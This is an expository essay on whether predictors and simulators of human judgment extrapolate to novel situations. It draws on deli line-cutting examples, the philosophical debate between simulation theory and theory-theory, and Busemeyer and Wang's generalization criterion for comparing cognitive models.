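# Whether Outside Predictors of Human Judgment Generalize to Novel and Counterfactual Situations

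## What outside predictors and simulators are, and the ways a situation can be new

Researchers in psychology, economics and computer science build models that forecast what people will choose or judge. An outside predictor maps a description of a situation to a human response without running the process by which people reach that response. A simulator forecasts the response by running the same kind of process that people use. With enough data, an outside predictor can be very accurate on situations that resemble past ones. It is harder to know how far that accuracy extends to dilemmas nobody in the data has faced, or to judgments nobody has yet made, and whether a simulator's accuracy would extend any further. The same problem arises when economists forecast the effects of a new policy and when people try to get machines to learn human values from human behavior.

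Customers at a deli are served first come, first served, but the rule has familiar exceptions. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) gives a few. A customer who has dropped his soup spoon can probably go to the front for a clean one, and someone who only wants tap water usually can too. A customer who wants a soda probably can't, even if serving it would delay the line no longer than serving water. *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) has other examples, including a diabetic who urgently needs sugar and a customer whose apple turned out rotten. Now suppose a man goes to the front to hand the cashier a wallet he found on the floor, and no researcher has ever asked anyone about wallets. Would most people accept it?

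A neural network trained on past ratings converts the sentence into numbers and returns a rating that fits the pattern of those past ratings. The forecast will be high if the numbers for the wallet sentence are close to those for the dropped spoon, and low if they are close to those for the customers who walk up to buy something. The network has no representation of a delay or a grievance unless training happened to produce one.

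A model with stated psychological assumptions starts from variables that somebody chose. In a study of cutting in line, Awad and colleagues had participants estimate how long the cutter would delay the line, how much the cutter would gain, how much the people in line would lose, and what would happen if people could always cut for this reason. An equation can combine these four estimates using weights fitted to old cases. Suppose a new case involves someone cutting in line to hand in a lost wallet. The delay is short, and letting everyone cut for this reason seems fine, but the cutter gains nothing. The wallet's owner gains, and the equation has no variable for the owner. The forecast might still be right despite this omission.

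A person asked the same question can imagine standing fifth in line as the man goes past, and notice whether she minds. She doesn't need a list of relevant variables, but she has to imagine the scene properly (for example, whether she sees the wallet before she gets annoyed), and her reaction has to resemble most people's. A machine that worked this way would have to meet the same two requirements.

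### From equations to simulators

Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, gives a general form that covers the network and the equation alike. Let *x* be the description of a situation and *y* the response. A prediction rule *f* turns the one into the other. The analyst picks a class of permissible rules, F, and takes the member of it with the lowest average error on *n* recorded cases:

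$$f^* = \arg\min_{f \in F} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here ℓ is the penalty for predicting *f*(*x*) when the true response was *y*. Different kinds of outside predictors differ mostly in the choice of F.

F is enormous for a theory-free predictor, and a general learning algorithm determines the form of the rule from data. A neural network with a single intermediate layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs, given enough units. A random forest, another common choice, averages many decision trees, each of which divides the space of situations into regions and predicts the same value throughout each region.

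For a theory-based model F is small: the equations state psychological assumptions and leave a few parameters for the data to settle. One version of expected utility theory, for example, values a lottery that pays *z*ᵢ with probability *p*ᵢ at

$$\left(\sum_i p_i z_i^{\alpha}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

with one free parameter, α, for the person's attitude to risk. At α = 0.5, a coin toss between 100 dollars and nothing is worth 25 dollars for sure. Prospect theory, the best-known rival, also lets people misperceive probabilities and treat losses differently from gains.

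A hybrid model is a learning algorithm that receives a theory's components or predictions as inputs. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, call the components "insights", meaning single tendencies such as loss aversion. They call the predictions "foresights", meaning the numbers a complete working theory gives for the case at hand. The algorithm learns from the data how much weight to give each input. Liang also describes the reverse arrangement, in which the theory fixes the equation and a neural network fills in a part of it, such as the utility function.

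The idea of a simulator comes from a debate about how people understand one another's minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) illustrates it with a chess player who wants to guess her opponent's next move. She pretends to have the opponent's beliefs and goals, decides what move she would make, and predicts that the opponent will make the same one. In the rival account, she works out the move from a stored theory of how people behave.

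"Simulation" is ambiguous here. A computer simulation of the weather uses information about weather and contains no weather itself, but the philosopher Susan Hurley counted a process as simulation only if it reuses the mechanism being simulated. On her view, a mental image built from detailed knowledge about vision does not simulate seeing, however good the likeness, unless the visual mechanism itself produces the image. Read strictly, this seems to exclude every machine, since no machine has a human brain to reuse. Jane Heal, another philosopher in the debate, argued that the definition should make no commitment about mechanisms. If the kind of process is what counts, a machine can qualify, just as a brain and a computer can both parse a sentence.

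These categories are regions on a scale, and many systems fall between them. One is BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), a model of choice between gambles. In *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, Marantz and Plonsky (2025) describe it as treating choice as the outcome of partly biased mental sampling, combined with sensitivity to expected values. BEAST is a theory-based model, but its steps are meant to be ones people take when choosing. It samples a few ways the gambles could turn out and leans toward the gamble that did better. If people do this too, running BEAST carries out a small part of the process they use, which places it between an equation and a simulator.

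Language models are harder to classify because their category depends on how researchers use them. Marantz and Plonsky fine-tuned language models on recorded choices, which made them theory-free predictors. They also used a language model to extract theory-inspired features from the text for a regression, which is close to a hybrid. Finally, they prompted language models to act as experimental subjects. This looks like simulation, but prompting a model to behave like a person does not show whether any person-like process occurs inside the network.

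The same caution applies to Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on more than ten million human choices from 160 experiments (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*). Binz, Akata and colleagues write that Centaur can "simulate" behavior, meaning that it can generate whole runs of choices when given its own responses as input. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, write that such networks "posit no architecture, commit to no mechanism". By that description, these networks are outside predictors.

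### A ladder of novelty

Awad and colleagues expect a system trained on examples to err when an exception "differs dramatically from anything in the training set". But a case can differ a little or a lot, and in several respects. It helps to have the main possibilities in rough order:

1. New people on old problems. Binz and colleagues fitted Centaur to 90 percent of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10 percent, who had done the same experiments.
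2. New problems from the same generator. Plonsky and colleagues ran a forecasting competition with 270 choice problems, all from a single space of possible problems. Entrants had 210 to work with, and the organizers kept 60 back until the deadline had passed.
3. Problems outside the fitted range. A model fitted on gambles over a few dollars has to forecast gambles over thousands, or a model fitted on people who hold up the deli line for seconds has to deal with one who would hold it up for an hour.
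4. New kinds of task. Binz and colleagues left every study of logical reasoning out of Centaur's training data, then tested it on reasoning problems based on the Law School Admission Test.
5. New conditions of life. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, cite Daniel McFadden's 1974 forecast of how BART, then a new rail system in the San Francisco Bay Area, would affect demand. Forecasts of this kind concern counterfactual judgments and choices, the ones people would make under conditions that have not occurred.
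6. Judgments under ideal conditions. What would the people in the deli line say about the wallet if they knew every relevant fact and had thought it over carefully?

The order is only rough. New people from another country may be harder to predict than new problems for the same people, and some tests fall between levels. For instance, Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on a version of a task about spaceships searching planets for treasure that used magic carpets instead, which changed the story but not the structure. They also tested it on a game of repeated choice among three options with unknown payoffs. The training data included such games with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three, so this game was new only in a fairly minor way.

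Whether a situation is new also depends on what the predictor receives. Marantz and Plonsky's gambles were ordinary numerical lotteries that a language model rewrote as prose without directly mentioning the payoffs or probabilities. The lotteries are of a familiar type, but an outside predictor receives only the descriptions, which are new. So the claim that a model generalizes means little unless researchers specify whether people, problems, or whole experiments were absent from the data.

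### When the situations change, and when the responses do

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations or responses that a model was fitted on and those it meets in a test. It comes in two main kinds. In a covariate shift the mix of situations changes while the way people respond to any given situation stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses a classifier that learns cats and dogs from photographs and then has to sort cartoons. The pictures are different, but a cartoon cat is still a cat. In a concept shift, as *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) defines it, the same inputs go with different responses. If people in one town forgive the customer with the dropped spoon and people in the next town don't, that is a concept shift. (Andrews and colleagues call it model shift.)

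A toy example from Andrews and colleagues shows why the difference matters. They fit two models to a single observation, that people value a coin toss between 10 dollars and nothing at 3 dollars. One model is expected utility theory with one free parameter. The other is a decision tree, which after one observation predicts 3 dollars for every lottery. When both models are applied to a group that values the same coin toss at 4 dollars, both predict 3 and are off by a dollar. This is a concept shift, and the theory gives no protection against it. Suppose instead that the lottery changes to one that pays 20 dollars with probability 1/10 and otherwise 10, which people value at 11 dollars. Expected utility theory predicts a little under 11, while the tree still predicts 3, for a squared error of 64. But Andrews and colleagues built the example so that the theory's structure holds across lotteries.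 A wrong theory could extrapolate to a bad answer.

The two kinds of shift are harder to tell apart in really new situations. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that the usual measure of a shift in responses is ill-defined when training and test situations do not cover the same range. The wallet is such a case. If a forecast about it fails, the model may have extrapolated badly from a stable pattern of judgment, or people may judge found property by different standards than they use for soup spoons. The data cannot separate these explanations because there are no earlier wallet ratings to compare with. A new policy adds to the difficulty because it can change both which situations people face and how they respond to them.

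### Scoring a forecast

Suppose researchers put the wallet case to 100 people, and 80 accept it while 20 object. A model's forecast is the probability *p* that a person will accept. Squared error, which Marantz and Plonsky average over their choice problems, is the squared difference between the forecast and the observed share, here (*p* − 0.8)². Negative log-likelihood, which Binz and colleagues average over responses, is higher when the model gave the actual answers lower probability. Here the average is −(0.8 ln *p* + 0.2 ln(1 − *p*)) nats. Lower is better for both measures.

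| Forecast share who accept | Squared error | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.090 | 0.693 |
| 0.70 | 0.010 | 0.526 |
| 0.80 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| 0.99 | 0.036 | 0.929 |

The first row is an even guess, which scores ln 2. With *k* options an even guess scores ln *k*, so raw scores from tasks with different numbers of options are not comparable. The last row shows that the two measures can rank forecasts differently. The overconfident forecast of 0.99 beats the even guess on squared error but does much worse on negative log-likelihood, because 20 people gave an answer the model had given a probability of 1 percent.

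Even the perfect forecast scores 0.500 rather than zero, because people differ and the description of the wallet case contains nothing about which of them will object. The noise ceiling is the best performance any model could reach given this randomness, although for an error measure it is a floor. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) calls the corresponding quantity irreducible error, and scores a model by how much of the achievable improvement it delivers. If the even guess is the baseline, the forecast of 0.70 delivers (0.693 − 0.526) / (0.693 − 0.500), or about 87 percent, of that improvement.

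The ceiling on a model's accuracy depends on the information it receives as well as on the people it predicts. Liang notes that information about the respondents, or about how the experimenter framed the question, can make better predictions possible. For example, if older people object more often, a model given respondents' ages has a higher ceiling than one without them.

To estimate a ceiling, researchers need many answers to the same question. With enough of them, a lookup table that stores the best prediction for each situation comes close to the limit. With few, the observed share of people giving each answer is unreliable. Marantz and Plonsky had about 31 participants per problem. If the true share is 80 percent, a sample of that size will typically miss it by about seven percentage points, so even a perfect model would show a squared error of about 0.005. *Perceived face similarity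 reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) estimates upper and lower bounds on the ceiling. The upper bound comes from predicting each participant from the average of everyone who saw the same stimuli, including that participant, which inflates the apparent accuracy. The lower bound leaves that participant out of the average.

These calculations require data on what people said or did. Researchers can ask a hundred people the wallet question, and planners could count BART's passengers once the trains ran. But nobody has a sample of fully informed, perfectly careful deli customers, so researchers can't compare a forecast of their judgment with an observed share or a ceiling on accuracy.

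## The argument that only a simulator would extrapolate, premise by premise

The idea of a simulator came out of a debate that began in 1986, when the philosophers Jane Heal and Robert Gordon independently attacked the view that people predict one another from a stored theory of how minds work. The philosopher Alvin Goldman joined them in 1989. In *Replication and Functionalism* (1986, reprinted 2003), Heal compared using such a theory to viewing other people as we view stars, clouds or rock formations, as complicated objects whose insides we have to guess at. She thought it much more plausible that people replicate each other's thinking.

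In Gordon's example, he works out what he would do if he heard footsteps in the basement. He pretends that he hears them and keeps the rest of his beliefs, including the belief that footsteps would be unlikely without an intruder. Then he decides what to do. To predict someone else, he does the same after adjusting for the differences between himself and that person.

Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*, rejected this view but clearly described the mechanism it needs. A person's decision-making system normally takes in beliefs and desires and sends its decisions to the systems that control movement. To simulate another person, she would disconnect that last link, so that the system runs "off-line", and feed in pretend beliefs and desires that match the other person's. She then expects the other person to decide whatever the system decides. She doesn't need to know how the system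 works. Davies (1994), in *The Mental Simulation Debate*, quotes Goldman's two conditions for success: the simulator's process and starting state must both be relevantly similar to the target's.

Philosophers call the rival view the theory-theory. Its defenders include Stich and Nichols and the developmental psychologists Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman, who think children revise their theory of the mind between the ages of about two and a half and four. The theory can be tacit, just as speakers follow rules of grammar they cannot state. Stich and Nichols also use "theory" broadly to mean any stored body of information about a subject, even one spread across the connection strengths of a neural network. In that sense, a theory-free predictor also contains a theory, though no psychologist wrote down its assumptions.

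### How each account handles a new case

*Second Thoughts on Simulation* (Stich and Nichols, 1995) works through an example on both accounts. Sven believes that all Italians like pasta. He meets Maria, and someone tells him she is Italian. The task is to predict what Sven will say if asked whether Maria likes pasta.

On the theory-theory, the predictor has a stored principle about how people form new beliefs from old ones. The principle might be roughly that someone who believes that all Fs are G, and learns that *x* is an F, will usually conclude that *x* is G. She substitutes Italians for F, liking pasta for G and Maria for *x*, and infers that Sven will come to believe that Maria likes pasta. She applies the principle to Sven's beliefs much as she would apply a physical principle to falling objects.

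A simulator gives her own reasoning system two pretend premises, "All Italians like pasta" and "Maria is an Italian". The system processes them as usual and produces "Maria likes pasta". The simulator may know many Italians who dislike pasta, so some further mechanism has to label the conclusion as Sven's instead of letting her simply believe it.

Both methods work even if she has never heard of Sven or Maria. The stored principle has blanks that any content can fill, and the reasoning system can use any content as a premise. So far, simulation has no advantage in novel cases.

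A simulator might have an advantage in more complicated cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sketches the principle a theorist would need to predict what someone will do after losing a credit card. The principle is roughly that if someone believes something bad will happen unless they do *x*, wants to prevent it, doesn't expect *x* to cause anything worse, and so on, then other things being equal they will probably do *x*. A simulator just asks herself what she would do if her own card were missing.

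In *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, Heal (1994) thought that the "and so on" and the "other things being equal" leave out most of what the theorist must know to apply the principle, which includes which background facts matter and when other things are not equal. People who try to write explicit theories of inference and decision keep running into this difficulty, and one version of it is the frame problem in artificial intelligence. Heal granted that people know some generalities, such as that beliefs and desires tend to lead to action. But she thought a person can learn what a particular set of beliefs will lead to, given a particular desire, only by thinking those beliefs through herself. She suggested, without trying to prove it, that no theory humans could know would give such specific predictions.

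### The argument

Heal, Gordon and Goldman were explaining how people understand each other, and they weren't ranking forecasting methods. Still, their contrast suggests an argument about anything that predicts human judgment, whether a person or a machine:

1. Behavioral data constrain a predictor only where there are data.
2. Many functions agree on the data and diverge elsewhere.
3. A simulator handles a new input with the process that handled the old ones.
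4. The judgments that matter most lie outside the data.
5. So outside predictors are unreliable where it matters, and simulators are not.

Premise 2 is the easiest to check, because it is a piece of mathematics. Suppose researchers ask about customers who hold up the deli line for various lengths of time. They find that 80 percent of people accept a delay of 10 seconds, 70 percent accept 20 seconds, and 60 percent accept 30. For any number *c*, the following curve passes exactly through all three observations, with *t* the delay in seconds and *a* the share who accept:

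$$a(t) = 0.9 - 0.01t + c\,(t-10)(t-20)(t-30)$$

With *c* = 0, the curve is a straight line. With *c* = 0.000005, it bends, but between 10 and 30 seconds it stays within 0.2 percentage points of the line, and researchers would need hundreds of thousands of participants to tell the two apart in that range. At a delay of 60 seconds, the line gives an acceptance rate of 30 percent, and the bent curve gives 60 percent. If *c* is −0.000005 instead, the rate at 60 seconds is 0 percent.

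How much the functions that fit the data can diverge on new cases depends on which functions the analyst allows. If the analyst allows only straight lines, two observations determine the line, so only one function fits. A theory-based model gets much of its stability from restricting the allowed functions, though people's patience may not follow a straight line.

### What constrains a predictor outside the data

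Premise 1 is false if it means that nothing constrains a predictor outside the range of its data. A learning algorithm has to return some answer for 60 seconds, and its design strongly affects that answer. A random forest will return something near 60 percent, because it treats every long delay like the longest in its training data. A network built from rectified linear units, which are very common, fits the data with straight pieces, so it continues in a straight line beyond its last bend, unless a final step limits the answer to between 0 and 100 percent. Many training methods also favor smooth curves over wiggly ones. Researchers call such tendencies inductive biases.

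An inductive bias helps only if it suits the subject. Random forests weren't designed to model the patience of deli customers, and three observations below 31 seconds can't show whether a flat forecast or a sloping one is right at one minute. So premise 1 needs rewording: outside the data, a learner's predictions depend heavily on its biases, and a good fit inside the data is weak evidence that those biases are right. This weaker premise keeps most of what the argument needs. Researchers can get better evidence by fitting a model to one experimental design and scoring it on another.

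A more serious difficulty comes from physics. Stich and Nichols's 1992 paper describes an engineer who wants to know how a newly built plane will behave at a certain speed. She can put a model in a wind tunnel, which is a simulation, or she can sit down with the specifications and a textbook of aerodynamics and calculate. No air flows through the calculation. In the same way, astronomers predict the path of a comet they have only just discovered, with nothing like a comet inside their equations. If the laws are general enough, an outside predictor can extrapolate a very long way. (The wind tunnel needs some theory too, since the engineer has to know which properties of the plane to copy.)

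People extrapolate when they anticipate where a thrown ball will land, but nobody has the ball's flight mechanism in her head to run off-line. Stich and Nichols infer that people must be using stored information about how objects move. So extrapolation in general doesn't require simulation, and a defender of the argument has to say that human judgment is a special case.

Heal's point about background facts is the best reason to think so. Physicists can ignore almost everything about a comet except its position, velocity and a few other quantities, whereas almost any fact might matter to whether a man may cut in line. But Heal was speaking of theories that a person could know, and a network with billions of connection strengths doesn't have to be short enough to write on a page or simple enough for a child to learn. Whether human judgment is regular enough for such a network to find general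 patterns in it is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between domains. Such regularity seems more likely in choices between lotteries, where a few amounts and probabilities describe the whole problem, than in judgments about moral exceptions.

### What a simulator needs

Read literally, premise 3 describes a trained network as well as a simulator. The network's connection strengths stay fixed after training, so it processes a sentence about a found wallet the same way it processed the sentence about a dropped soup spoon. A simulator differs from the network because its process resembles the one in people. Goldman's two conditions state what a simulator needs in order to predict people correctly, and either condition can fail.

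Stich and Nichols report in their 1995 paper that Paul Harris, a psychologist who defended simulation, named two sources of error. First, the simulator may start from pretend inputs that don't match the real situation. In the wallet case, someone who imagines the man holding the wallet up for everyone to see will predict too generous a reaction if the people in line see only a man walking past them. Second, people don't always act on the decisions they reach by practical reasoning. One can add a third source, since the simulator's own decision-making system may work differently from the other person's.

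Simulators probably get the inputs wrong more often in novel situations, which is where the argument requires them to do well. A person who has stood in many lines knows what people in lines notice, but she has less evidence about what people would notice in a situation nobody has been in. Psychologists have documented many cases in which people mispredict others. Stich and Nichols also warned that pretend inputs always differ somewhat from real ones, so a determined defender of simulation theory can blame every failure on the inputs. They asked simulation theorists to specify in advance which features of the inputs have to match. Anyone who claims that simulators are reliable on new dilemmas, given the right inputs, needs to do the same.

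People may also change how they judge when a case is strange enough. Someone who normally judges line-cutting at a glance may stop to reason from principles or ask a friend. A machine that reproduced only the quick judgment would then keep using a process that people had abandoned.

Harris's favorite example is much more favorable to premise 3. A researcher asks English speakers whether various sentences are grammatical, then asks another speaker to guess what most of them answered. The guesser would probably do very well, even on sentences she had never seen. Harris proposes that she reads each sentence, notices whether it sounds right to her, and assumes that others agree. Stich and Nichols accept this. She reads the same sentences as the others, so the inputs are easy to get right, and speakers of a language share most of its grammar.

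But according to the linguists both sides of the debate draw on, she checks how a sentence sounds by applying a tacit grammar, which is a theory in the broad sense. Because the grammar is general, she can judge sentences nobody has written before. Simulating lets her use the grammar without having to discover its rules, which linguists have been trying to do for decades.

Premise 2 comes up again with machines. Suppose a company claims that its model runs the human process, based on the model reproducing people's past answers. Many processes could reproduce those answers and then diverge from people's answers in new cases. A person simulating another person has separate grounds for expecting a similar process, since they belong to the same species and often share a culture. The company would need separate evidence too, perhaps from the model's internal workings, its response times or the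 kinds of mistakes it makes.

Conversely, a learner that started as an outside predictor may come to implement something like the human process, if that is the most economical way to fit sufficiently varied data. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij et al., 2024) offers a proof that learning human-like behavior from samples is computationally intractable in general, but training might still succeed in a particular domain. A learner that did arrive at the human process would count as a simulator, so the argument would allow for it to extrapolate.

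### Whether simulation is a theory in disguise

The encyclopedia entry *Simulation Theory* describes a doubt Daniel Dennett raised in 1987 about the contrast between simulating and theorizing. If he pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what he will do when the wind blows, what comes to mind depends on how much he knows about the physics of bridges. He asked why pretending to be another person would be any different. Goldman answered that some simulations are driven by a theory and others by a process. Someone pretending to be a bridge can rely only on her knowledge of bridges, but someone pretending to be another person can use her own working human mind.

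Davies saw that this answer may not be enough. He had developed a definition of tacit knowledge from a suggestion by the philosopher Gareth Evans. Under this definition, a person tacitly knows a theory if her internal causal structure matches the theory's logical structure. Each principle in the theory must have a corresponding component in her, so that if the component changes, all the conclusions that depend on the principle change together. A decision-making system running off-line might fit that description. If it does, the simulator has a tacit theory, and the two accounts are no longer distinct.

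Heal illustrated the worry by supposing that she could unhook her heart, feed it pretend inputs and watch what it did. If she wanted to know how someone's heart would respond to three flights of stairs, she could test her own and get an answer of 120 beats a minute. Her heart's size, layout and muscle resilience would all affect her answers. If an illness changed one of these features, a whole group of answers would shift, just as they would if she changed an axiom in a theory. By Davies's definition, she would therefore have a tacit theory of hearts simply because she has a heart she can consult.

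Davies tried to solve this by looking at what the simulator imagines. If she imagines "I believe that all Italians like pasta", she is thinking about a belief, and a mechanism that takes her from there to a further belief could embody a principle of psychology. If she imagines only that all Italians like pasta, she is thinking about Italians, and the mechanism embodies no psychology. Heal objected that the predictor still begins with a thought about what Sven believes and ends with one about what he will believe, and that the pattern connecting the two is psychological. She concluded that the dispute shouldn't be about mechanisms. On her account, the ability to think about other people's thoughts is an extension of the ability to think about whatever those thoughts are about.

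Stich and Nichols drew the line elsewhere in 1992. They counted any use of one's own decision-making system as simulation, even if that system itself works by consulting a theory of decisions, as the philosopher Jerry Fodor believed. On their view, only information stored outside that system counts as a rival theory. *Simulation, collapse and humean motivation* (2003) finds little risk of collapse when people simulate reasoning about what is true, as in Sven's case. It finds a very great risk when they simulate reasoning about what to do, if decisions are Humean, meaning roughly that beliefs move people to act only in combination with desires.

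The collapse undermines the philosophers' dispute more than it undermines the argument about extrapolation. Heal observed that a theory embodied in an inner model seems bound to be true if the model really is similar to what it predicts. That is a good reason to trust her heart as a model for a staircase nobody has climbed, but it depends on the heart having the right structure, and equations with the same structure would give the same answers. So even a defender who accepts everything else has to give up the claim that *only* a simulator would extrapolate. Using the heart still has one practical advantage, since nobody has to work out its structure first.

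### What follows, and which premises experiments can test

Premise 4 holds only for some purposes. A shop forecasting next week's complaints about its lines is asking about familiar cases, while a government considering a law without precedent is asking about a new one. Some cases are also less new than they look. The wallet sentence is new, but it involves an ordinary delay and ordinary inconvenience to the people waiting. If people respond only to these, and not to the benefit to the wallet's owner, the data already cover the case.

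Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion claims more than they support. If past data are consistent with many forecasts, a good fit to those data gives little reason to trust any one of them, but the chosen forecast may still be right. The claim about simulators needs Goldman's conditions, but is useful with them. If there is independent evidence that a system shares the human process, and someone can give it the right inputs, there is a reason to trust it on new cases that goodness of fit alone can't provide.

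Experiments can test some of these premises much more easily than others. Most experiments compare theory-free predictors with theory-based models, for example a random forest with expected utility theory. Neither kind of model runs the process by which people choose. If expected utility theory forecasts better on new lotteries, that is because its equation usefully constrains the forecast where there are no data. This result bears on premises 1 and 2, but it would count against the argument's conclusion, because expected utility theory is an outside predictor and it extrapolated.

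Premise 3 is harder to test. BEAST, the sampling model of choice between gambles, comes closer to a simulator, but if it does well on new problems, that could be because its sampling steps resemble human ones or just because they make a good formula. Studies of people predicting other people test the premise more directly, because we can be much more confident that the two use similar processes, and researchers can vary how unfamiliar the situation is.

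## The generalization criterion for choosing among cognitive models

Psychologists had long tested models by fitting them to one experiment and checking how well they predicted a different one. Busemeyer and Wang (2000) formalized this practice in *Model Comparisons and Model Selections Based on Generalization Criterion Methodology*. Their generalization criterion fits each model's parameters to the results of one experimental design, then ranks the fitted models by how well they predict the results of another. A design is the set of conditions in an experiment, such as a list of gambles or a list of delays at a deli counter.

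Busemeyer and Wang assumed that every model is wrong in its details, and they wanted a method that would still pick out the one built on sound principles. For example, a straight line relating recall to elapsed time is too simple a model of forgetting, but it can fit about as well as any other when the data are few and noisy. A high-order polynomial is too flexible, but with plenty of precise data it can fit better than a model based on what psychologists know about memory. They argued that the usual methods tend to choose one of these two bad models, and that large samples make the polynomial the more likely choice.

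### Why larger samples favor flexible models

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds a penalty for each free parameter to a measure of how badly a model fits. Let δₐ and δ_b be the average negative log-likelihoods of models *a* and *b*, each with its best-fitting parameters, and suppose *a* has *p* more parameters than *b*. Per observation, up to a constant factor, the comparison comes down to

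$$(\delta_a - \delta_b) + \frac{p}{N}$$

where *N* is the number of observations and a negative total favors *a*. Suppose *a* has four extra parameters and fits better by 0.01 nats per observation. With 100 observations the penalty is 0.04, so *b* wins. With 10,000 it is 0.0004, so *a* wins. The advantage in fit stays about the same size as the sample grows, while the penalty shrinks toward zero. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) penalizes parameters more heavily in large samples, but its penalty per observation shrinks toward zero too.

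Cross-validation seems safer, since it scores a model on data kept back from fitting. A researcher splits the responses at random into a calibration half and a validation half, with the same conditions *X* in both. Let *S*₁(*X*) and *S*₂(*X*) be the observed shares in the two halves, and μ(*X*) the shares in the whole population. As the sample grows,

$$S_1(X) \to \mu(X) \quad\text{and}\quad S_2(X) \to \mu(X)$$

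As the sample grows, the two halves become nearly identical, so a model that fits one better will almost certainly fit the other better. With a million answers about the deli line, a curve that passes through the shares in one half will pass through those in the other, regardless of its values at untested delays.

If the aim is to predict more people under the same conditions, the flexible model is the better choice, provided its predictions come closer to the true shares. Busemeyer and Wang treated cross-validation and their generalization criterion as complementary, and considered cross-validation useful for small samples and repetitions of the same design.

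### The procedure

The generalization criterion has six steps:

1. Divide the complete design into a calibration design *X*₁ and a generalization design *X*₂.
2. For each model, find the parameters that minimize the discrepancy between its predictions and the data from *X*₁. The discrepancy can be squared error or negative log-likelihood.
3. Check that the standard errors of the parameters are small. If they aren't, go back and choose a better calibration design.
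4. Keep the parameters fixed and compute each model's predictions for *X*₂. If the models hardly disagree, choose a different division.
5. Compute the discrepancy between these predictions and the data from *X*₂.
6. Select the model with the smallest discrepancy.

For two models *a* and *b*, write *Q* for a model's predictions, θ for its parameters and *D* for the discrepancy. The comparison is

$$g = D[Q_a(X_2, \theta_a(S_1)),\, S_2(X_2)] - D[Q_b(X_2, \theta_b(S_1)),\, S_2(X_2)]$$

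A positive *g* favors *b*. The formula needs no penalty for extra parameters, because neither model's parameters were fitted to the data from *X*₂.

Busemeyer and Wang illustrated this with imaginary consumers deciding whether to buy a product. The product's utility ranges from 0.01 to 5.00, and the true share of consumers who buy it rises with utility along an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. They fitted three models to the shares at utilities up to 3.50: a straight line, a cubic polynomial and a logistic curve. The logistic curve has the same general shape as the true curve but doesn't match it exactly. They used the exact population shares, so the data had no sampling noise.

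Within the calibration range, the cubic model came closest to the true share of consumers who would buy, but it predicted poorly above a utility of 3.50. The published coefficients make sense if utility is measured from the middle of the calibration range. In that case, the cubic's predicted share peaks at about 94 percent near a utility of 3.3 and falls to about 39 percent at 5, where the true share and the logistic model's forecast are both above 99 percent. The linear model predicted that more than 100 percent of consumers would buy.

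The coefficients show that the cubic lost the first test, but the margin is uncertain. Busemeyer and Wang repeated the exercise with a fifth-order polynomial, calibrating on the middle 100 levels of utility and testing on the 400 levels outside them. They print the same generalization scores for both exercises, 3.64 for the logistic curve and 9.56 for the polynomial, although the test levels and the polynomials differ, so at least one pair of scores is almost certainly a misprint.

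### Large payoffs and the missing variance term

The more realistic demonstration of the criterion starts from an experiment in which college students chose between two risky actions. Action A wins money in state 1 and loses money in state 2, and action B does the reverse. The 29 conditions varied the amounts and the probability of each state. Busemeyer and Wang used 17 conditions with small to medium payoffs to calibrate the models and 12 with large payoffs to test them.

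They did not score the models on the students' own choices. They fitted a version of decision field theory, which Busemeyer and Townsend had published in 1993, to those choices and then treated the fitted model as the truth. From it they generated 2,000 choices per condition, and they repeated this 55 times. The probability of choosing A was

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2.86\,d/v}}$$

where *d* is the difference in expected utility between the actions and *v* is the variance of that difference across the two states. If A is much better in one state and much worse in the other, *v* is large, people find it hard to tell which action is better overall, and their choices are closer to an even split.

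The comparison included three models. The oversimplified model had a single parameter, for the curvature of utility. The overly complex model had six, which let it change the shapes of the utility of gains, the utility of losses and the perceived probabilities separately. Neither of these models had a variance term. The principled model had a variance term, with two parameters, but wrongly assumed that utility was proportional to money. The scores below are relative to the true model, and lower is better. G² is twice the total difference in negative log-likelihood.

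| Model | Free parameters | Variance term | AIC, calibration | G², large payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversimplified | 1 | No | 840.8 | 6,420 |
| Overly complex | 6 | No | 44.8 | 74,216 |
| Principled | 2 | Yes | 176.8 | 272 |

AIC would have chosen the six-parameter model, which then predicted the large-payoff choices worse than even the oversimplified model did. Its G² works out to about 1.55 nats per choice worse than the true model's. A 50/50 guess has a total loss of only 0.69 nats per choice, so it would have predicted the new choices better. The principled model was only about 0.006 nats per choice worse than the true model.

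Large payoffs were so revealing because formulas with and without the variance term make similar predictions when payoffs are small. Suppose the two states are equally likely and a dollar is worth one unit of utility. In state 1, A pays 1 dollar and B loses 1 dollar. In state 2, A loses 50 cents and B pays 50 cents. Then A is better by 2 in one state and worse by 1 in the other, so *d* is 0.5 and *v* is 2.25. The formula above predicts that 65 percent of people choose A. Without the variance term, the formula 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵈ) predicts 62 percent, which is hard to distinguish from 65.

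Multiplying every payoff by ten raises the difference *d* tenfold, to 5, but raises the variance a hundredfold, to 225. The formula with the variance term then predicts 52 percent, and the one without it predicts 99 percent. A model with six parameters can probably adjust its curves enough to imitate the effect of the variance over small and medium payoffs. But nothing in its equations moves choices closer to 50 percent as the spread of outcomes grows, so there is no reason to expect the imitation to hold for larger payoffs.

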